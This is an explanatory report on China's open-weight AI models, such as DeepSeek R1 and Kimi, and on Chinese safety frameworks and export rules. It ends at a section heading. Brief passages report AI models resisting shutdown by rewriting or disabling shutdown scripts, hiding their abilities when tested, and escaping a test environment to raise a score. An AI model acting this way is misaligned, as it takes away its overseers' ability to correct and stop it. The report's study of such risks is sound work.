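# China's open-weight AI models and frontier safety work after DeepSeek

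## Open weights, frontier risk and the Chinese bodies involved

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published the weights of a reasoning model called R1, and Chinese companies have since become the world's largest source of open-weight models by downloads. Over the same period Chinese institutes, regulators and companies have written risk frameworks for advanced AI, tested models for dangerous abilities and begun to attach conditions to publishing weights. Some of this safety work is probably a response to the rise of Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese concern about AI safety is older than R1, and other events in those two years could have led to the same documents.

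Open weights matter to frontier risk because much safety practice relies on a developer keeping its model on its own servers, where it can filter and monitor the model's use and withdraw it. A company that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as holding what the model has learned. Producing them takes a great deal of computing power, but anyone can copy them by downloading a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's app or permission. They can also change how the model behaves by training it a little further on new examples, which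 engineers call fine-tuning.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. For an AI model, it would also have to cover the training data and training code, because nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. Few releases include both. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles four leading Chinese model families and lists the weights, architecture and code as open for each, but not the training data. Chinese officials and companies usually still call such releases "open source".

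For safety purposes, the weights are the part that matters, since a person can misuse a model without its training data. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Chinese developers have also been loosening their terms. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, then released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which permits nearly everything.

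### What publication takes away

When someone asks a hosted chatbot for help with a piece of malware, the request goes to the company's servers, where a filter may block it. If the request gets through, the company may notice a suspicious run of similar requests through monitoring and can close the account. If the requests exploited a weakness in the model, engineers can fix it once for every user. In a bad enough case, the company can take the model offline.

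Once someone downloads a model, the company that developed it cannot see their requests, has no account to close and cannot recall the copy. It can release a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it. In November 2026 the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published a document devoted to this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that the general framework it builds on handles medium-level risks by checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the company's interface, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. All three require the company to control access to the model, which it can no longer do after publishing the weights. The document adds that labels on AI-generated content become unreliable, because a user who runs the model privately can leave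 out or strip the watermark. A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot reverse a release.

Released weights retain the behaviour the developer trained into them, such as refusing dangerous requests. Early experiments suggest that this behaviour holds up poorly when a hostile user trains the model further.

One recent test gives an idea of how much work the server-side protections can do. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's guardrails active and in 40% without them. Anyone who had tested only the hosted service would have put the rate at less than a third of what a downloader could expect. (The guardrails did not bring it to zero, either.)

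Closed models share some of the risks of open ones. Tse and colleagues concede that customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's own interface can sometimes override its safeguards, and that hosting companies see little of what people finally do with the output. Not everyone can exploit a large open model directly, either, because running and retraining the biggest ones takes expensive hardware and expertise. For now, that concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. But such a group needs to strip the safeguards only once. It can then publish the altered model for people with no special skill to download.

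### Frontier risk and three kinds of safety work

"Frontier" models are the most capable of the day, and frontier risk is the severe harm they could cause or enable. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, use the phrase for catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control. The Chinese documents of 2026 mostly list similar risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning that a model's operators can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop it.

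"AI safety" in a Chinese text can mean something other than frontier risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they deal chiefly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Singer and colleagues found the same range of meanings in Chinese evaluators' tests. Some look for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image, while others, the only ones relevant to frontier risk, check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals.

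Open weights make several parts of frontier-risk work harder, including handling misuse and setting rules for release. A company that hosts its model can hope to catch misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use by a person or group, as it happens. A company that publishes weights has to deal with misuse beforehand or leave it to others afterwards. It also cannot recall the weights, whereas a hosted model can be withdrawn after launch, so publishing weights seems to call for a separate and more cautious judgement.

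Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Evaluators can reasonably test a hosted service as customers will use it, including its filters. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluations of open-weight models should measure the most that a skilled and well-funded adversary could get out of the model after altering it.

Public weights do not obviously increase every frontier risk. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because substantial evidence is lacking. Concordia's own shutdown test is slightly at odds with that omission. It covers only one behaviour in one model, but that behaviour is a warning sign for loss of control and was much more frequent without the provider's guardrails.

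### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Alibaba followed with its Qwen3 family on 29 April, Moonshot AI with Kimi K2 on 11 July and Z.ai with GLM-4.5 on 28 July. Companies that had kept their models closed also began to open them. The search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent advocate of proprietary models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, counted more than 100 Baidu releases there in 2025, up from none in 2024. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot offered its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to paying customers on 23 October and released the weights to the public on 4 November. On 3 December DeepSeek published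 a policy that sets conditions for opening its most capable future models.

Developers took up these models quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, and American models had 723 million. About 70% of the new models built on existing ones in February 2026 had a Chinese base. Among models published by South Korean accounts, the share derived from Chinese ones rose from 22% in 2025 to 49.3% between January and August 2026, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026).

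Download counts are a rough measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. Sources also disagree about the period that Qwen's 3 billion downloads cover. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, assigned them to the previous six months, whereas CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the same figure as a cumulative total across all platforms. Chinese models also lead in usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the week to 22 November 2026, the Chinese models among the nine most used handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which such traffic is measured), while the American models among the nine handled 19 trillion. Yicai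 Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* warns that this is not global market share, since most companies also sell access directly.

### The bodies involved

Most of the Chinese work on open weights and frontier risk comes from a dozen organisations.

| Body | What it is |
|---|---|
| TC260 | The national standards committee for cybersecurity; author of China's AI Safety Governance Framework |
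| Cyberspace Administration of China | The internet regulator, which oversees public generative AI services |
| Ministry of Commerce | The ministry in charge of export controls, including controls on technology |
| CAICT | The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry that also tests models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state-backed research laboratory that builds and tests models; co-author of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework |
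| Concordia AI | An independent social enterprise for AI safety and governance; co-author of that framework and of its open-weight companion |
| CnAISDA | The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions |
| DeepSeek | A start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; maker of R1 and the V series |
| Z.ai | A company, formerly called Zhipu, with roots in Tsinghua University; maker of the GLM models |
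| Moonshot AI | A Beijing start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers; maker of Kimi |
| Alibaba | The e-commerce and cloud computing group; maker of Qwen |
| MiniMax | A start-up that turned from closed to open releases in 2025 |

CnAISDA launched in February 2025, a few weeks after R1, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. It presented itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, trace its origins to worries among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, after which well-connected advisers looked for a body that could speak for China on frontier risk. R1 can therefore hardly have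 caused its founding, though it may have made the launch more important.

In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues described CnAISDA as a body that represented China abroad and advised the government. It was not a testing agency, although members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran evaluations under their own names. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Evidence that Chinese safety work adapted to open release therefore has to come from elsewhere.

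### What would count as adjustment

A Chinese document that discusses catastrophic risk, or mentions open source in passing, is weak evidence of attention to open-weight risk, because a developer with an entirely closed model might have written it. A document is stronger evidence if it sets separate rules for weights, so that permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish it. Tests are more informative when evaluators switch off the service guardrails, because someone who downloads the model in effect does the same. Research is stronger evidence if work on tamper-resistant safeguards is growing faster than work on other safety topics, since Chinese AI research has been expanding in most directions.

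Even these signs could have other causes. The most serious alternative is that the models became much better. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each model's weight release and the earlier release of the first public proprietary model with an equal score on a common index. R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. Models that good would worry a safety team whether or not their weights were public. Openness also adds to the risk from greater capability, because people who download a stronger model can misuse it in more ways, so it may not be possible to separate the effects of the two exactly.

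News from American laboratories may also have prompted DeepSeek to publish its policy in December. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) set the policy beside OpenAI's statement of 18 November that it had paused training of internal models to meet safety standards, and Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run from November to January. DeepSeek's policy came out within weeks of both. A scheme with risk tiers and an ethics committee was presumably in preparation before then, but the news could still have affected when DeepSeek published it.

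The effect of foreign pressure is harder to determine. American officials have tested DeepSeek's models and published the results, and a Chinese company with users abroad has reason to show that it takes such findings seriously. It might do this regardless of what it thought of the risks.

Chinese developers have commercial reasons both to publish their weights and to delay publishing them. They earn little from the weights themselves and hope, as Meinhardt and colleagues explain, that wide adoption will bring customers to their paid products. This gives them a motive to keep publishing, and perhaps to support safety rules that keep publication respectable. But they may also want to hold back their best model for a while so they can sell access to it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights. On the first of those days, Willison (2026) recorded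 the company's promise of a release date in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is using such a delay to test the model or to sell it. The delay counts as a safety measure only if the company shows what it checked during that time and what result would have stopped the release.

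## What the Chinese state has written about open models

In October 2026 the Chinese government drafted export rules that treat publishing a model's weights differently from offering the model online, which is some evidence that the government is adjusting to open release. But the draft makes publication easier than some other ways of sending a model abroad, and most of it seems meant to keep foreigners from getting Chinese technology. Concern about what people might do with a downloaded model is clearer in a voluntary safety framework from the month before.

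Official texts on AI vary widely in legal force. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans and "opinions" that set goals for ministries and local governments. Officials direct money and attention towards these goals, but no regulator can fine a developer for ignoring a plan or opinion. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 writes voluntary guidance for companies. The Ministry of Commerce's export catalogue is binding, and companies need a licence to export technologies it lists as restricted. All these texts are evidence of officials' stated priorities, but they are much weaker evidence of why officials chose those priorities or what happens to a company that disregards the texts.

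### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

The Chinese state began pairing support for open source with calls for control seven years before DeepSeek published R1. In July 2017 the State Council made "open source and openness" one of the four basic principles of its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Large language models hardly existed then, so open source in the plan meant shared software platforms and cooperation between companies and universities.

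In July 2025, six months after R1, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that Li called for AI to be an international public good and argued that humanity should always control it. At the conference, the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it supports cross-border open-source communities and asks for technical safety guidelines for them. The plan is a diplomatic document addressed largely to other governments, and it does not bind Chinese developers. The request for safety guidelines is still more specific than anything on open source in the 2017 plan.

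The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, a programme for spreading AI through the economy, followed in August 2025. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the research institute CAICT (中国信息通信研究院), describes their aim as a cycle in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation. The State Council backed open-source communities, asked for ways to reward contributors, and encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' records. The risks it named were mostly those of everyday products, such as opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination. It did not set a separate condition for publishing the weights of a powerful model.

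Xi Jinping spoke at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended, according to Concordia AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Xi backed open source first and "security and controllability" second, and traces the pairing to earlier official texts. A speech by Xi carries more weight with officials than most regulations do, but developers cannot tell from this one which models would be too dangerous to publish. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) records that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The company evidently did not take the speech as a warning.

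The official texts acknowledge that China promotes open source partly to gain influence among poorer countries. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with model access in place of development finance. The "AI Plus" opinions also promise to help Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities.

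Cheung and Wang infer other motives from scholars' articles and company founders' remarks. China has far less computing power than the United States, and publishing models lets developers elsewhere help improve them. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

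In these documents, Beijing uses "security" to include sovereignty and development, and open weights can make the country more secure in that sense. An official who promises both open source and security may therefore see little tension between them, and the promise alone is poor evidence that the official is worried about misuse.

### Three versions of the national safety framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The framework is more useful than the plans and speeches for judging what the state thinks of open models, because the committee lists specific risks and revises the list each year.

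*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the framework as voluntary, and version 3.0 is too. It is still somewhat stronger than ordinary advice. In a state television interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can judge companies against the framework, and suggested that companies that follow it will also win more trust from customers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue further binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through the yearly updates. Lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new obligations for developers in it.

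Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, four months before R1. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It already included frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that autumn, but it covered open models in less depth. TC260 warned that a flaw in a foundation model passes to the products that other companies build on it, which is true of closed models too. Otherwise, TC260 mainly presented open source as a way to make China's supply of AI software and chips less dependent on any one source.

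TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, after DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released strong open models. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, mentions leading enterprises among those that helped to draft it, so it probably reflects what companies would accept as well as what worried regulators. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in the new text about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Abuse differs from an inherited flaw because someone deliberately uses the model to do harm, even though it may work as its developer intended. The timing suggests a response to the open releases, but it would also fit a response to a year of rapid progress in models of every kind.

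TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dated 14 September 2026, is the most explicit version. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre among the drafters. The framework's central statement on open models is a single sentence in a list of model risks, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. The committee writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

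Those two properties distinguish a downloaded model from a hosted one, and a committee thinking only of closed models would have had no reason to mention them. Their inclusion in version 3.0 is good evidence that Chinese officials have adjusted their thinking to open release. TC260 also criticizes closed models and does not conclude that they are safer. In the preceding sentence, it complains that their makers design the safety mechanisms alone, using rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust, and that the mechanisms are poor at judging context.

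Elsewhere TC260 describes frontier risks without distinguishing open from closed models or discussing whether the weights of a model that poses such risks should be public. It expects AI to let more people carry out cyberattacks, because an attacker can now direct a complex operation in ordinary language. It says AI may also help people build and share autonomous cyberweapons. In a box on unexpected behaviour, it cites reports of a model that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that hid their abilities once they noticed they were being tested. One model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems while trying to raise its test score. In the preface, the committee also worries about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

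TC260's principle for grading risk does not fit open weights very well either. Under the framework, officials and companies are to choose safety measures according to where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A hospital installing a diagnostic system can assess all three, but a developer about to publish weights can describe only the model's capability and has little idea where or how widely people will use it. The framework also makes promoting innovation "the first priority", which gives officials who are unsure some reason to let a release go ahead.

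Open weights are a secondary theme in version 3.0 of the framework. The presenter of the television interview with Wen highlighted new provisions on the security of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain, including a list of things that people may not do when they download and use open models. These prohibitions apply to users, and those who intend misuse are the least likely to obey them. They may work better against careless companies in China, which regulators can find and inspect. Asked about the balance between safety and innovation, Wen said only that higher risk should bring stronger measures. He named the rise of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, as the main change since version 2.0.

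Testing of AI systems seems to lag behind what the state has written. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, told the state broadcaster that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The report, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on a system that combines companies' self-assessment with outside verification and regulators' spot checks. Li described the system as already built, but Wang's remark suggests that it is not yet in regular operation, at least for open-source components.

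### The Ministry of Commerce meetings

Another part of the government was discussing binding measures before TC260 finished version 3.0. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss restricting exports of their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang identify the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the host as the Ministry of Commerce. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so the talks cannot have been only about open weights.

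According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, officials considered export restrictions or licences that might cover both open and closed models. They also discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. Later that month, a speaker on the Sinica Podcast mentioned reports that the talks might also cover transferring training data and weights overseas.

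Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that talks on the controls had been under way since June, with the state planning agency also involved, but had produced no decision or published rule. The much-quoted tier scheme for open models came from a meeting of legal scholars and was not government policy.

Most of what Reuters reported concerns leakage. Punishing theft protects secrets, but published weights are no longer secret. Limits on funding deal with who owns a company. Safety may have been a consideration, since RANE also points out that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The American government had imposed controls on 12 June that cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. Chinese officials could have wanted similar powers because they feared what such models can do or because Washington had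 just used its own, but the reports don't establish which.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The Ministry of Commerce has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and its spokesperson described this as routine in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft adds 40 technologies and would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

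Most of this was a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on the ministry's online platform before exporting any of the listed technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) also distinguishes the draft list from the registration duty already in force. The ministry said registration was meant to help it learn how much demand there is for such exports, manage them better and guard against potential risks.

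The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law ranks core data, the sensitive data most vital to national security, above important data. TC260 gives a technical reason in version 3.0, warning that sensitive information from training data is hidden in a model's parameters and can leak out. Anyone who has the weights can search for it for as long as they like. Open publication therefore risks exposing Chinese secrets, and a weak model could expose them as easily as a strong one.

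Scale or performance can also bring a model under the draft. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds, any one of which is enough for a restriction:

- at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- capability that ranks in the world's top ten.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 each have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong (荣) ranks it in the top ten for capability.

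The draft would ban the export of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other agents would face restriction if they meet certain thresholds, which 荣 lists. One is the ability to break a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Another is the ability to choose among 200 or more outside tools and pick correctly at least 90% of the time. An agent that meets these thresholds is valuable, but whether it is dangerous would depend on its tasks, which the thresholds don't cover.

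How a model is treated then depends on how it leaves the country. Suppose that a Chinese company has a new model with three trillion parameters, trained on no core data. Offering it abroad through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests) would not count as exporting technology. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes using a model as an online service from moving the underlying technology abroad. The company would need a licence to install the unpublished model on servers in another country or to sell the rights to it. The licence to publish the weights would be automatic.

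| What the company does | How the draft treats it |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Outside the catalogue |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad, or transfers its ownership | Ordinary licence |
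| Exports a model trained on core data | Banned |

The ministry said the automatic licence lets a company export practically as soon as it reports the export. Older releases need no licence, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) included both points in its subheading, along with the restriction on models above two trillion parameters. The automatic licence presumably does not cover models trained on core data, since their export is banned.

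Closed models are therefore treated more strictly. 荣 notes that Ernie 5.0, as a closed model, cannot use the exemption for public technology, while the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max can. A ministry worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to set the rules this way, because anyone can download open weights, while a customer who installs a closed model on its own servers is a known party under contract.

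The arrangement makes more sense as a response to cases like Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. 荣 argues that this case did much to shape the export rules. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between 2 and 2.5 billion dollars. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus declared the deal over. Officials objected that technology developed in China was about to pass into American ownership. The case did not involve publishing weights.

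### The first registrations

The first companies known to have registered, DeepSeek and MiniMax, both make open models. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that the two had completed the process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

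People outside China had long been using both companies' models, so the registrations opened no new market. They show that the ministry was operating the system within a week and processed open releases quickly. Six days would be a short time to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the published account mentions no such test.

The same post quotes two lawyers from the firm Dacheng, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, who took part in the consultations. They said that the control points for some AI items had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns. They did not say whether the companies had asked for the automatic licence, which suits them very well.

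Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while registration was compulsory and the comment period was still open. The model's predecessor was well above the parameter threshold, so Moonshot probably had to register it. The short wait between the model's commercial launch and the release of its weights is consistent with an automatic licence being granted as described. The comment period ended on 15 November, but the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. Until they do, registration remains the part that companies have to comply with.

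### Misuse, leakage and political content

Two entries in the draft relate closely to frontier risk. The ministries would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered these proposals alongside the release of a new downloadable model from Z.ai. The company's earlier model, GLM 5.2, had already come close to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

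The ministry explained the ban much as a safety researcher might. In its answer on AI, printed in full in 第一财经's *商务部：中方主张在相互尊重、平等互利基础上，与各国开展人工智能对话合作* (2026), it warned that technology for generating malicious code could harm national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. It spoke of preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control, and put these aims ahead of its support for open source.

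The scope of the two entries is uncertain. They plainly cover a tool built to write malware, but it is less clear whether they cover a general-purpose model that can also find vulnerabilities, which is the kind Chinese companies publish. If the ministry classed such a model as restricted technology, the automatic licence for open source would seem to allow its release anyway. Companies would have to stop publishing such models if the ministry applied the ban to them, but nothing so far suggests that officials intend this.

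Most of the other AI entries concern the leakage of technology to other countries. Global Times, a state newspaper, presents them this way, quoting the trade scholar Cui Fan on the need to keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. These entries include the restrictions on chip design and on agents for defence and core government work. Such an agent could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the draft would ban its export even if it did only routine clerical work for a ministry, provided it did that work well enough. The thresholds for large models are harder to classify because training compute and capability rankings are rough signs of both danger and commercial value, and the ministry did not explain why it chose them.

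Political content plays little part in the reported export rules but is more of a complication in TC260's framework. The committee warns that attackers can bypass a model's guardrails and make it output "illegal information", and that false or biased training data can disturb its alignment with approved values. In Chinese law, illegal information includes both forbidden political speech and material that most countries would restrict. A Chinese official who calls for stronger guardrails, as Wang did, may have either in mind. The sentence on open models is ambiguous in the same way, because a user who strips a model's safeguards may remove its political refusals as well as its refusal to help make a weapon.

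The state has so far described the misuse risk of open weights without making publication depend on it. DeepSeek went further in its own policy of 3 December, undertaking not to publish its most capable models without a documented safety margin, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). In early commentary, Concordia AI told its readers that the export draft was "not the end of open weight", and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was still allowing open release while making clear that it could stop it. Registration gives the ministry a practical way to stop releases, because a company with a new model above the thresholds must now report to the government before it publishes the weights. Officials could later require an ordinary licence for models that fail a safety test, much as several Chinese legal scholars have proposed.

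## Arguments for publishing weights and for limiting it

Chinese scholars and company founders defend open weights mainly by arguing that they make China more independent and help it compete with richer American companies. The case that publication is also safe depends partly on Chinese models trailing the American leaders and on the largest models being expensive to run, both of which may change. The central argument for limits is that nobody can take published weights back, which would still be true if those conditions changed.

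### Whether openness makes models safer

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, defended open source on safety grounds in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. She shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Her institute at Tsinghua University summarised her remarks in CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She said that open source has risks but helps people find and fix safety flaws promptly, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

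1. Outsiders find flaws in a model more easily when they can examine it themselves.
2. Once someone has found a flaw, developers can repair it.
3. The makers of closed models do not let outsiders examine them.
4. Open models therefore become safer than closed ones.

Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models. But he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

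That concession covers finding flaws, but Fu Ying's argument is weak on repairing them. Repairs to ordinary open-source software work because users want and install them. Someone who wants a model to write malware will keep the unrepaired version. Weights are also harder to inspect than software. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), by the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, contrasts the deterministic logic of code with the matrix of parameters that makes up a model. Engineers can work out what code will do by reading it, but they have to run a model to find out what it will do, and they can do some of that testing on a closed model through its API.

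Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, made a similar case in an internal memo soon after Reuters reported on the Ministry of Commerce meetings. Tang wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that Z.ai has a commercial interest in openness. The article also mentions an open letter in which 100 cybersecurity experts protested against Washington's restriction of a frontier model. They argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway. This argument is stronger than Fu Ying's because it doesn't require anyone to repair the published model, only that defenders use it to fix weaknesses in other systems before attackers find them. Their success probably depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and small companies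 install the fixes.

Fu Hongyu, who directs an AI governance centre at the Alibaba Research Institute, wants lighter rules for open models than for closed ones. According to the newsletter China Policy, Fu argued in June 2025 that open-source communities produce their own controls, such as scrutiny by other developers and more transparent safety research. In *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* (2026), Fu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi add that open-source AI has not produced "incremental risk". The idea is close to what English-language writers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If openness adds no such harm, there is little reason to restrict it.

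When each new model is compared with those already public, the baseline rises with every release. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds little danger, even as the total danger grows. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this complaint about OpenAI. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues call that standard a moving target. They criticize DeepSeek and Alibaba more strongly, because both published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

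### Independence and computing power

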